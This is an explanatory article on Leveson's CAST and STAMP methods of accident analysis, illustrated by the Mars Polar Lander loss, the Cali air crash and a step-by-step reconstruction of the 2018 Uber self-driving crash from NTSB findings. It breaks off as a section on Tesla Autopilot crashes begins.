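# CAST: systems-theoretic accident analysis applied to AI incidents

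## What is CAST, and how does it explain accidents?

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is a method for working out why an accident happened. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it for systems in which software, operators, managers and regulators all help keep things safe. An analyst starts from a loss that has already occurred, such as a plane crash or a contaminated water supply, and asks why the people, organisations and machines that should have prevented it acted as they did. CAST is based on STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory that accidents come from inadequate control of a system's behaviour. A broken part can make control inadequate, but some accidents happen without any part breaking.

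### The loss of the Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. As planned, it turned for entry so that its antenna pointed away from Earth, but it never made contact again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a board of inquiry. Nobody expected the board to find a cause, because the spacecraft had sent no data during its descent. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) nevertheless traced the loss to descent engines that shut down too early. The board had little doubt about this but could not rule out other causes.

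SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* explains that each of the three landing legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect the ground, and the software was designed to stop the engines when it received a signal from these sensors. But the sensors gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, high above the surface. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the software began to act on the sensor data at an altitude of 40 metres and would have cut the engines at once. The lander would then have fallen and hit the ground at 22 metres per second.

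That is a chain of events in which the legs unfold, the sensors pulse, the software registers a landing, the engines stop, and the lander falls. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, argues that no component failed. In engineering, a component fails when it does not perform its intended function, which its requirements define. Sensor noise was normal for these legs, and the software responded to their signal as its requirements specified. Leveson therefore classifies the loss as a component interaction accident, which arises from the way working parts affect one another, rather than the more familiar component failure accident.

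The JPL board did refer to a "software error", which seems to contradict the claim that the software "worked as specified". According to the Dr. Dobb's account, engineers on the project knew about the false signal and there was a requirement to ignore it, but the requirement did not describe the signal specifically, and the software designers did not allow for it. The software therefore met the specification the programmers had, but it was further from what the project team as a whole wanted. The flaw was in how knowledge passed from one group of engineers to another, and inspecting a sensor or a processor would not have revealed it.

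The chain also omits the reasons the flaw survived until launch, and the board found many. The project had to deliver a lander for about half the cost of its predecessor, Mars Pathfinder. JPL kept a team of roughly ten people to oversee the contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics, where much of the development staff worked 60-hour weeks for long periods and a few people worked 80. Many key technical areas had a single engineer. Lockheed Martin ran a full-scale test of the landing gear, but a wiring mistake kept the sensors from sending a signal, and the engineers did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring, as Spaceflight Now reported. When engineers later tested a similar lander, the sensors tripped in four runs out of five.

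One detail in the board's report is harder to fit into a chain of events than any of these. After losing the Mars Climate Orbiter, built under the same programme, in September 1999, JPL asked more than 50 senior experts to look for ways the lander might fail too. They listed a premature touchdown signal, but the contractor's description of the software and its testing left them without concerns. They signed off their report two days before the landing.

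Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the paper that introduced STAMP, gives a general reason why chains mislead. An investigator can always trace a chain one event further back, so the place where the tracing stops, and with it the "root cause", depends on a stopping rule and often on finding someone suitable to blame. The links are as open to choice as the events. Her example is an American Airlines flight that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot asked for clearance to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo, then typed "R" into the flight computer. The computer took this as a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Nobody disputes either event. But Leveson lists seven explanations of how the first led to the second, and each is logically sufficient:

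- The captain entered the waypoint without the usual check by the other pilot.
- The crew did not verify what the change of course would do to the flight path.
- The approach chart and the computer used different identifiers for the same beacon.
- The display gave no warning that the first beacon listed was not the nearest.
- The airline had not trained crews for duplicate identifiers.
- The supplier of the charts and the navigation data had not told airlines how the two differed.
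- No international standard governed such databases.

An investigator could attribute the accident to pilot error by picking the first of these seven factors, or to a gap in regulation by picking the last. Leveson wants the analysis to include all seven, each at the level of the system where it operated. *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare teaching slides from her university, calls the habit of looking for a single root cause "root cause seduction". According to the slides, belief in a single root cause gives an illusion of control, the organisation fixes a symptom, and the same accident happens again.

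### Safety as a matter of control

STAMP is based on the claim that safety is an emergent property, meaning one that appears only when the parts of a system interact. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, because reliability is the probability that the valve meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions. But whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it. Either property can exist without the other. A chemical plant may make its product reliably while leaking toxins into the neighbourhood. An operator who ignores a written procedure is unreliable, but acts safely if following the procedure would have caused an explosion.

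Treating safety as a property of the whole system requires stating what the system must not do. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines the terms for this. A loss is anything that stakeholders find unacceptable to lose, such as lives, property, a mission, a reputation or sensitive information. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. Toxic gas escaping from a plant is a hazard even when the wind carries it out to sea, because engineers can control the gas but not the wind. A safety constraint is a condition the system must meet to prevent a hazard. For the lander, the hazard was reaching the surface too fast, so the constraint was to touch down at a speed the legs could withstand. This implies a narrower constraint on the software, that it must not stop the engines before the lander is down.

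Leveson shows the same derivation with an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave every control where it was and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and froze the controls as instructed. By coincidence, the catalyst had just gone in and the water flow had only started to increase. The water stayed at a trickle, the reactor overheated, and its contents blew out through the relief valve into the open air. More reliable parts would not have prevented the accident, because the missing constraint was that water must be flowing whenever catalyst begins to flow. For the software, this means always opening the water valve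 before the catalyst valve.

In STAMP, constraints are enforced by the safety control structure, a hierarchy of controllers from legislatures at the top to software and machinery at the bottom. A controller is any person, organisation or machine that acts on a process to keep it within constraints and receives information back about it. Legislatures constrain regulators through laws and budgets, regulators constrain companies through standards and certification, managers constrain engineers and operators through policies and resources, and so on down to a computer that opens a valve. Information returns up the hierarchy through reports, audits and test results, and through accidents when those fail. Leveson draws two such hierarchies, one for developing a system and one for operating it. An aircraft manufacturer may control only the first, but it has to tell airlines what its safety analysis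 assumed about flying conditions, and it needs to hear from them how the aircraft behaves in service.

The JPL Special Review Board did its work before Leveson published STAMP, so its investigators established the facts by other means, and only the arrangement here is STAMP's. At the bottom of the lander's hierarchy, the flight software controlled the engines. Lockheed Martin's engineers controlled the software through requirements, reviews and tests, a small JPL team controlled Lockheed Martin, and NASA headquarters agreed to the main trade-offs. The information passed upward was poor at every level. The leg sensors falsely indicated contact with the ground. In the landing-gear test they gave no signal, so the test did not reveal the problem. JPL's reviewers raised concerns, and the project usually closed them on the basis of the contractor's answers, without independent technical support.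 The project had also saved money by leaving out data transmission during the descent, with the agreement of senior management at headquarters and at JPL. The board thought this defensible for one project but not for a programme that meant to land on Mars again, since the designers of the next lander would have no descent data to learn from.

A control structure also changes over time. Leveson's example is the chemical plant at Bhopal in India, the site of the worst industrial accident in history. Over a long period, the company switched off refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut staff. No single decision made the plant dangerous. By December 1984, she argues, almost any slight error would have released the gas, and calling the particular error that did so the root cause would be "misleading at best". STAMP therefore describes safety as a continuous control task, which an organisation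 can perform well for years and then neglect.

### Inside a control loop

Every link in the hierarchy has the same basic form. A controller issues a control action, the action changes the controlled process, and feedback about the process returns to the controller, which acts again. For example, a thermostat controls a room's temperature, and an aviation authority controls an airline. Delays occur throughout the loop. A valve takes seconds to respond, and a safety standard can take years to write. A controller that doesn't account for these delays will act on outdated information.

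Leveson takes from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby four conditions that a controller has to meet before it can control anything:

1. It must have a goal. A thermostat on which nobody has set a temperature has nothing to hold the room to.
2. It must be able to act on the process. A nervous passenger who stamps on the floor of a car has a goal and a good view of the road, but no brake.
3. It must have a model of the process. A guest in an unfamiliar shower can turn the tap and feel the water, and will still get scalded for not knowing that the heat arrives ten seconds late.
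4. It must be able to find out what state the process is in, a condition that control theorists call observability. A cook with a windowless oven and a broken thermometer may know everything about baking and burn the bread all the same.

STAMP relies heavily on the third condition to explain accidents. The process model is a controller's representation of the process it controls, and in a person it is called a mental model. It includes the current state of the process, the required relations among its variables, and the ways the state can change. A thermostat needs only one or two variables, while air traffic control needs many. People who supervise automation also need a model of how the automation behaves, and the Cali crew's was wrong. The control algorithm is the rule or procedure a controller uses to determine its actions from its process model and goals. In a computer it is program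 logic, and in a person it may be a checklist, training or habit.

Distinguishing the process model from the control algorithm helps identify the right remedy, as two accidents described above show. The lander's control algorithm was sound, since it stopped the engines when the lander was recorded as being on the ground, but its process model recorded a landing that had not happened. It needed a better way of establishing that it had landed. At the English reactor, the computer had a correct report of low oil but a bad rule for responding to it, so the remedy was to improve the rule.

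Leveson holds that component interaction accidents most often happen because a controller's process model does not match the process. Sometimes the model is wrong from the start because the requirements were wrong. More often, perhaps, it becomes inaccurate over time because the controller lacks good feedback. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators commanded a valve to move, and an indicator showed that it had. The valve had not moved, but the designers had wired the indicator to show only that power had reached it. When several controllers share a process, their models can also disagree. A Milstar military satellite went astray after launch because of bad data in a software file. Nobody had tested the software with the real file, because everyone assumed that somebody else was doing so.

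In STAMP, an unsafe control action is a control action, or the lack of one, that leads to a hazard. Analysts sort these into four kinds. In the first, a controller doesn't give an action needed for safety, as when the reactor's computer withheld cooling water. In the second, it gives an action that creates a hazard. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. The pilots applied high engine power, believing that the thrust reversers had deployed to slow the aircraft. The reversers had not deployed, so the aircraft sped up and hit an embankment.

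The third kind is an action that comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, like the lander's engine shutdown. The fourth is an action that stops too soon or goes on too long. For example, pilots in a flight simulator at the University of Graz kept breaking the brake pedals, which did not happen in the real aircraft. The simulator's software left out the slight dip of the nose that lets pilots feel the aircraft has stopped, so they pressed the pedals longer and harder than they needed to. Punishing the pilots or fitting stronger pedals would not have supplied the missing feedback that caused the problem.

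The four kinds apply equally to managers and regulators. For example, a standard is a control action that comes too late if a regulator publishes it three years after the technology has changed.

### CAST and its sister method STPA

STAMP is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and gives no procedure for analysing one. Leveson and Thomas name STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) and CAST as the most widely used methods built on it. Engineers use STPA during development to find hazards, and the scenarios that could produce them, while they can still change the design. CAST starts from a loss or near miss and works back to its causes in five steps, from assembling the facts to drawing up improvements.

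The Mars Polar Lander illustrates how STPA and CAST differ. An engineer using STPA in the design phase would have asked when the command "stop the engines" would be dangerous, answered "while the lander is still in the air", and then looked for anything that could lead the software to issue it there. A false signal from the legs is an obvious candidate. An analyst using CAST in 2000 would have started with the false signal already known. The analyst would then have asked why engineers who knew about the signal did not describe it to the programmers, why nobody repeated the landing-gear test, and why a group of experts who had thought of this failure accepted a description as sufficient evidence against it.

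STPA examines how a system's controls could fail, and CAST examines how they did fail in an accident, so both need the same diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. A company that has done an STPA on its product therefore already has most of the model a CAST team would need after an accident, and the team can use what it learns about how the controls really worked to update the STPA.

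Leveson set out STAMP in the journal *Safety Science* in 2004. She built on the work of Jens Rasmussen, who had modelled risk management as a hierarchy from government down to the shop floor, and extended the idea of control to the technical system itself and its development. Her early trials of the theory covered the Milstar satellite, two American helicopters that American fighters shot down over Iraq in 1994, and an E. coli outbreak in the water supply of Walkerton, Canada. She said the model would probably be of little use in lawsuits because it does not assign blame to a particular person or group. Her 2011 book has a chapter on CAST, and in 2019 she published a practical guide, *CAST Handbook: How to Learn More from Incidents and Accidents*.

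None of those early cases involved AI. Analysts have since applied STAMP to crashes of automated vehicles, algorithms that governments use to make decisions about citizens, the release of a language model, and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Few of these studies are full CAST analyses of actual failures. Others apply STPA to possible harms. Several of the best-known AI failures have no published CAST analysis, only reports by crash investigators, courts, auditors or the companies themselves. A CAST account of such a failure has to be reconstructed from those reports, as it was for the lander.

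## How is a CAST analysis carried out, and what does it find in the 2018 Uber crash?

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with its own experimental driving software, and a paid test operator sat behind the wheel. The main account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a background document from the same investigation, covers the software.

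The NTSB did not use CAST, so the analysis below is a reconstruction that applies the five steps of Leveson's *CAST Handbook* to the NTSB's facts. Neville Stanton published a CAST analysis of the crash in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (2019), but he wrote it eight months before the final report and had to rely on a preliminary report and press accounts.

### Step 1: Assemble the basic information

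An analyst first defines the system, the loss, the hazard and the safety constraints, since these determine which facts to collect. The loss here is Herzberg's death. The system is Uber's road-testing programme, which put the car on the road and determined how it would behave. The hazard is a test car heading for a person without slowing down or steering away. Uber could not control where people walked, so a pedestrian away from a crosswalk is an outside condition that the system had to handle. The resulting safety constraints are that the car must avoid people in the road wherever they cross, and that a human must have enough time and information to avoid them whenever the software cannot.

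Next comes the sequence of events, which the Handbook wants without causes or blame attached. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a set route, at 45 mph. Its sensors included radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software used them to detect objects, sort each one into a class (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and predict where it would go. The NTSB reconstructed what it did with Herzberg from the car's own data:

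| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way | First detection, by radar |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the left lane | None |
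| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way | Steering plan no longer possible; a one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Unchanged | Hold ends; alert sounds; plans a gradual slowdown |

During these seconds, Herzberg was crossing the road from the car's left to its right. The car slowed from 45 mph to 39, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn. The operator looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

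This step also covers the physical equipment. The NTSB found no mechanical fault in the car, and the driving software reported no sensor failure. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber had set both to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with these systems on, in 20 versions that varied how Herzberg walked. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which makes the systems look more effective than they would be in practice. Thatcham Research, a British test centre, later recreated the situation on a track with a car of the same model and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

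The first step produces questions that the later steps try to answer. Why did the software change its classification so often, and why did that matter? Why did it delay braking in an emergency? Why was the Volvo's own automatic braking turned off? Why was the operator looking down, and why did nobody at Uber know that operators did this?

### Step 2: Model the control structure

The analyst then draws the safety control structure. For the Tempe crash, the NTSB's facts give roughly this one:

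| Controller | What it controlled, and how | What feedback it had |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety agency | Developers of automated cars, through voluntary guidance | Safety self-assessments that developers could choose to send in and the agency did not evaluate |
| Arizona's governor and transportation department | Testing on the state's roads, through executive orders and the power to suspend it | No required application or report for cars with a person inside |
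| Uber's managers | Operators, through training, rules and discipline | Video from a camera facing the operator; reports by operators on themselves and each other |
| Uber's engineers | The driving software, through its design and updates | Recorded drives; events that operators marked on a tablet |
| Vehicle operator | The car, through steering wheel, pedals and a disengagement knob | A view of the road; the tablet; audible alerts |
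| Driving software | The car, through steering, throttle and brakes | Lidar, radar and cameras |

Drawing the structure already shows some gaps. The software delayed braking partly to let the operator take over, but it had no information about whether she was looking at the road. The Volvo's emergency braking system was another controller of the same car, and Uber had disconnected it. The structure had also changed. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to a single operator.

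### Step 3: Analyse each controller

For each controller, the analyst describes what it was responsible for, what it did or did not do, what was wrong with its process model, and what made its action seem reasonable at the time. The last of these takes the most work, and a report that lists only mistakes omits it.

The driving software was responsible for the whole driving task along its route. It committed three unsafe control actions: it did not slow down for Herzberg in the 4.4 seconds between first detecting her and recognising an emergency, it then withheld braking for one second, and it sounded its alert too late for anyone to act on.

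This software kept an explicit list of objects with a predicted path for each, which can serve as its process model here, although it is disputed whether a trained network has one at all. Two design features made the paths wrong. First, the software predicted an object's path partly from its past positions, but discarded that history whenever the classification changed. Each time Herzberg's label changed, the software treated her as a new object with no record of movement across the road. Second, it assigned goals by class. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, assigned no goal to an "other", and never gave a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. Keeping the history might not have been enough. The table shows that at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had held long enough for some history to build up, but the software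 still predicted that she would travel along the left lane.

The control algorithm was a separate problem. According to the NTSB, Uber's design defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or deceleration that increased faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed its planned braking for one second to give itself time to confirm the hazard or the operator time to take over. After that second, it braked if it could still prevent a collision without exceeding either limit. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

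The limit on how fast braking could build up probably mattered more than the one-second delay. Under that limit, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the full permitted force, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, made for this reconstruction and not by the NTSB, suggests that braking immediately with both braking limits in place would have helped Herzberg only a little, cutting the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. By the same calculation, immediate braking with the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash would have cut it to the low twenties.

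Software doesn't judge what is reasonable, so an analyst has to ask why its designers built it the way they did. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because it worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for something that was not there. Sudden braking can be dangerous. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not link those crashes to the braking design, but they make the worry easier to understand. The designers relied on a trained operator to deal with any real emergency, but they did not have the car alert the operator when the delay began.

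The operator was responsible for watching the road and the software, keeping her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and taking over in an emergency. Her unsafe control action was failing to brake or steer until it was too late. Records from a video service show that her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it. In about the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. On the same stretch of road on the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data show no interaction. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react in time to stop.

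The operator was breaking a rule that could get her fired, which makes her the hardest case for the idea that people act in ways that seem reasonable to them. CAST requires the analyst to find out how the job looked to her, not to approve of what she did. She had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode. She had never received a reprimand, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. She sat alone, at night, with little to do as long as the software worked. It seems fair to infer that in her mental model the car could handle this road without her for several seconds at a time, and every earlier trip had confirmed it. The NTSB cites decades of research on automation complacency, the tendency of people to monitor a system less closely the more reliably it works. She was not unusual, either. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators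 breaking the phone rule, although it checked the videos infrequently, usually after somebody had reported an infraction. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine.

Uber's managers were responsible for making the tests safe, whatever the software's limits. They removed the second operator and kept the Volvo's emergency braking off without replacing all of its functions. Their process model, again by inference, was that an attentive person sat in every car, and their plan for emergencies depended on this. They could have checked it by watching the video recordings, which would have shown operators using their phones, but they rarely did. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of this operator before the crash.

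Each of these decisions had a reason. A new tablet had made recording events quicker, so one person could do both jobs, and using a single operator per car let Uber put more cars on the road. The Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals. The Volvo's brake module also had no way to choose between two sets of braking commands. The fleet's record must also have been reassuring, since only two of the 37 incidents involved an Uber car striking something. Nobody was responsible for reviewing these decisions together. Uber's group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no background in safety.

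Arizona's regulators were responsible for safe driving on the state's roads, but they let Uber test without applying for permission, describing its safeguards or reporting on its operators. A 2015 executive order required only that someone, inside the car or elsewhere, be able to direct its movement if necessary. A new order, issued 17 days before the crash, called for a written safety statement from companies testing empty cars, but companies testing with a person on board had only to follow existing law. The state seems to have assumed that a human in the seat made a test car about as safe as any other car, but at Uber that human was the weakest part of the system.

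The state's position was not unusual. The federal government traditionally regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, but an automated test car is partly both. NHTSA had set no safety standards for automated driving, and its guidance encouraged states to remove obstacles to it. In June 2019, 21 states still had no rules on such testing. Stanton adds that after California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars in a dispute about whether they needed permits, Arizona's governor encouraged the company to test in his state instead, perhaps in the hope of economic growth.

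Asking why an action seemed reasonable guards against hindsight bias, people's tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once they know it. Readers of the table above know from its first row that the object is a woman crossing the road, but nobody at Uber knew that in advance. Leveson therefore warns analysts against phrases such as "should have" and "failed to", which judge what people did by what the analyst knows now and don't explain why they did it. "The operator should have watched the road" is true, but it leads only to a reminder to do so, which Uber's training had already given her.

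In a statement attached to the final report, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, came close to this way of thinking. He asked why anyone would look at a phone 23 times in three minutes while in charge of a car, and pointed to the 73 uneventful trips. His diagnosis was "automation complacency", which he also applied to the managers who removed the second operator because the tests were going well. But that term names the behaviour without explaining it. A CAST analyst would go on to ask why a company that relied entirely on human attention had no system for measuring it.

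### Step 4: Find the systemic factors

So far each controller has stood alone. The fourth step looks for causes that affected several of them at once.

The clearest finding in the Tempe crash is that the safeguards all depended on the operator. The engineers could accept a one-second delay in braking because an operator was there. The managers could leave the Volvo's braking off for the same reason, and Arizona required nothing more of a car with someone in it. The operator appears to have relied on the software. Any one of these choices might have been tolerable if the others had been reversed. The NTSB similarly says that the effect of removing one layer of protection depends on which layers remain. The control structure also shows that several controllers, deciding separately, were counting on the same remaining layer.

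Different parts of Uber also had different models of the same streets. Its trainers taught operators to look out for people crossing away from crosswalks, and used motorised dummies on a closed course to practise for them. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such people, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Yet the software had no way to represent a pedestrian who meant to cross away from a crosswalk. As with the Mars Polar Lander's false touchdown signal, knowledge inside the organisation did not reach the people who decided what the software should account for. The NTSB reports each of these facts about Uber but doesn't say why the knowledge didn't reach them.

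The NTSB stresses safety culture most. Besides the missing safety division, it found that Uber had no formal safety plan and applied its rules inconsistently. The company required drug tests before employment, at random and after a crash, but this operator had never taken one, and her supervisor did not ask for one at the scene. As far as investigators could tell, drugs did not affect her driving. The missed tests are still evidence about the organisation, because a company that overlooks them is also unlikely to notice its operators watching television.

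The evidence for commercial pressure is weaker. Uber said that the change to one operator let it run more test cars, and Stanton mentions the race to release the first fully autonomous vehicle, but neither shows that anyone at Uber raised a safety concern and was overruled to meet a deadline. An analyst with access to the company would want to interview the people who made the decision.

### Step 5: Draw up improvements

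In the last step, the analyst recommends changes based on the findings, assigns each to someone who can carry it out, and arranges feedback on whether it works. The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from companies that test on public roads and to evaluate them. It asked Arizona to require an application that covers operator inattention and to have experts review it. It asked the association of state motor-vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same, and it asked Uber to finish building a safety management system, a formal set of procedures for finding and controlling risks.

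Uber had changed a good deal by the time it resumed testing in December 2018. Its software kept an object's history when the classification changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing at any point on the road. Uber had removed the one-second delay, the car would brake hard even when that would only make a collision less severe, and braking could build up four times as fast. Uber also moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking commands should take priority, so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Both companies had treated the conflict between the two systems as a reason to switch that braking off, but they solved it in nine months.

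The cars carried two people again. When the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. For CAST this may be the most important change, because it gave the managers routine feedback on whether that person was watching the road, as the rest of their plan assumed.

How well the software changes work is less certain. Uber ran the crash data through a September 2018 version, and NTSB investigators recorded that the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. But this was Uber's own simulation of a crash it already knew about. Uber also reported that false alarms had not increased without the delay, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, while the car that hit Herzberg had been travelling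 at up to 45 mph. Less had changed higher up the hierarchy. Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but in November 2019 any other company could still test there just as Uber had.

### Was it mainly a failure of control?

Stanton, a professor of human factors engineering at the University of Southampton, applied CAST to the crash as one of eight methods he compared for the RAC Foundation, a British transport research charity. He placed the flaws in a hierarchy from international bodies down to the car and the street. At the top, Volvo had allowed Uber to disable its safety system, and no international standard covered automated driving. Governments had no regulations for testing. The city had built a brick path on the central reservation that looked like a crossing, with small signs telling people not to use it. Uber's training and procedures did not stop operators from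 using phones. At the bottom, the car gave no warning of the pedestrian and did not brake. Stanton concluded that there were failures at every level, "to do mainly with control rather than feedback".

The NTSB's final report contradicts some of Stanton's facts. He describes the road as unlit, but the NTSB found street lighting and judged it good enough for a driver to see Herzberg. He writes that the operator looked up half a second before the crash, but the video shows it was about one second. He also writes that the software tried to use the Volvo's emergency braking but could not, because engineers had disabled it to avoid an erratic ride. According to the final report, the Volvo's braking was off because of the conflicts over radar and brake commands, and the worry about erratic manoeuvres explains the delay in Uber's own software. Stanton expected such details to change and thought they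 would not affect his comparison of the methods, which may be right, but they do affect his conclusion about this crash.

The final report describes missing or unused feedback at almost every link. The software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been. It did not alert the operator that it was delaying braking, and it received no information about where the operator was looking. The managers had video of their operators but rarely watched it. Arizona asked for no information about tests with a person on board, and NHTSA did not evaluate the information that companies volunteered. Most of this comes from the NTSB's findings on oversight and safety culture, which had not been published when Stanton wrote.

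On the final report's evidence, poor feedback explains much of the poor control, so Stanton's claim that the failures were mainly of control does not hold. Neglecting to review videos could also count as a failure of control, since reviewing them is a manager's task, and the same omission in a control loop often fits either category. But the two categories call for different remedies. If managers simply controlled operators badly, the remedy is stricter rules, and Uber already had a rule that could get an operator fired. If managers did not know what operators were doing, they needed a way to find out, which the new camera gave them.

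### What CAST adds to the NTSB's conclusion

The NTSB said the probable cause was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" because her phone distracted her. It also listed contributing factors. Uber assessed risks inadequately, oversaw its operators ineffectively and did not adequately address their complacency, all because of its safety culture. Herzberg, who had methamphetamine in her blood, crossed outside a crosswalk. Arizona's transportation department did not oversee testing sufficiently.

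Most of the reconstruction is therefore already in the NTSB's report, since it uses the NTSB's facts, but the two arrange those facts differently. A statement of probable cause has to put something first, and this one put the operator, the person closest to the crash. The agency says that it does not assign fault or blame, but someone who reads only the first sentence will conclude that a distracted driver caused the crash. The statement also omits the discarded tracking history, the delay before braking, the disabled Volvo systems and the missing federal standards, all of which the report covers at length. A CAST analysis doesn't name a primary cause, so it lists the operator's inattention as one of several unsafe control actions and explains why the inattention was likely to happen and likely to go unnoticed.

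CAST doesn't rank the factors it identifies, yet someone with money for one improvement might well want to know that, as the NTSB found, an attentive operator alone could probably have prevented the crash. Working from published reports also leaves CAST's central question partly unanswered. The two NTSB documents don't explain why the designers left out pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, what risk assessment, if any, Uber made before removing the second operator, or how it chose a one-second delay. A team using CAST inside Uber would have put these questions to the engineers and managers involved.

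In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022), the safety researcher Carl Macrae analysed the public investigation reports on the crash without using Leveson's model. He grouped the sources of risk he found into five domains: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. These overlap heavily with the factors above. The epistemic domain, which concerns what people knew and how they could know it, covers much of the same ground as process models and feedback. This overlap makes it less likely that the emphasis on organisation and knowledge is just a product of CAST's categories. However, Macrae relied on the same investigation, so his study cannot confirm the facts or fill the gaps in them.

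## What does CAST show about Tesla Autopilot and robotaxi crashes?

Driver-assistance systems and robotaxis present different control problems. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 driver-assistance system, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The software steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, so its supervisors are remote staff, the company that runs it and the regulators that license it.

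The evidence on Tesla comes from two NTSB crash investigations. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) covers a crash near Williston, Florida, and *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) covers one in Mountain View, California. The robotaxi case is a 2023 crash in San Francisco involving a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Philip Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) analyses it using two outside reports prepared for Cruise, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

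None of these investigators used CAST, so the analysis below is reconstructed from the facts they reported. STPA studies of driving automation can't replace this analysis, because they don't cover what a particular driver or company knew on a particular day.

### Two Tesla crashes

On 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S on a four-lane road near Williston. The Tesla hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and went underneath, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. Neither he nor Autopilot braked. The truck driver had a duty to give way, but the NTSB calculated that each driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the other and react. Tesla had not designed Autopilot or the car's automatic emergency braking to recognise vehicles crossing its path.

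The Mountain View crash happened on 23 March 2018, five days after the Tempe crash. A Tesla Model X was heading south on a highway where an exit lane splits off to the left. A triangle of pavement called a gore separates that lane from the main road and widens until it meets a concrete barrier. About 5.9 seconds before impact, Autopilot steered left into the gore. Two seconds later, it no longer detected the car it had been following, so it accelerated from 62 mph towards the 75 mph the driver had set. The Tesla hit the end of the barrier at 71 mph. The driver, a software engineer at Apple, did not brake or steer away, and he died of his injuries. A game was running on his phone, and the NTSB concluded that it had probably distracted him.

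The control structure for both crashes looks roughly like this:

| Link | Means of control | Feedback | What the feedback lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
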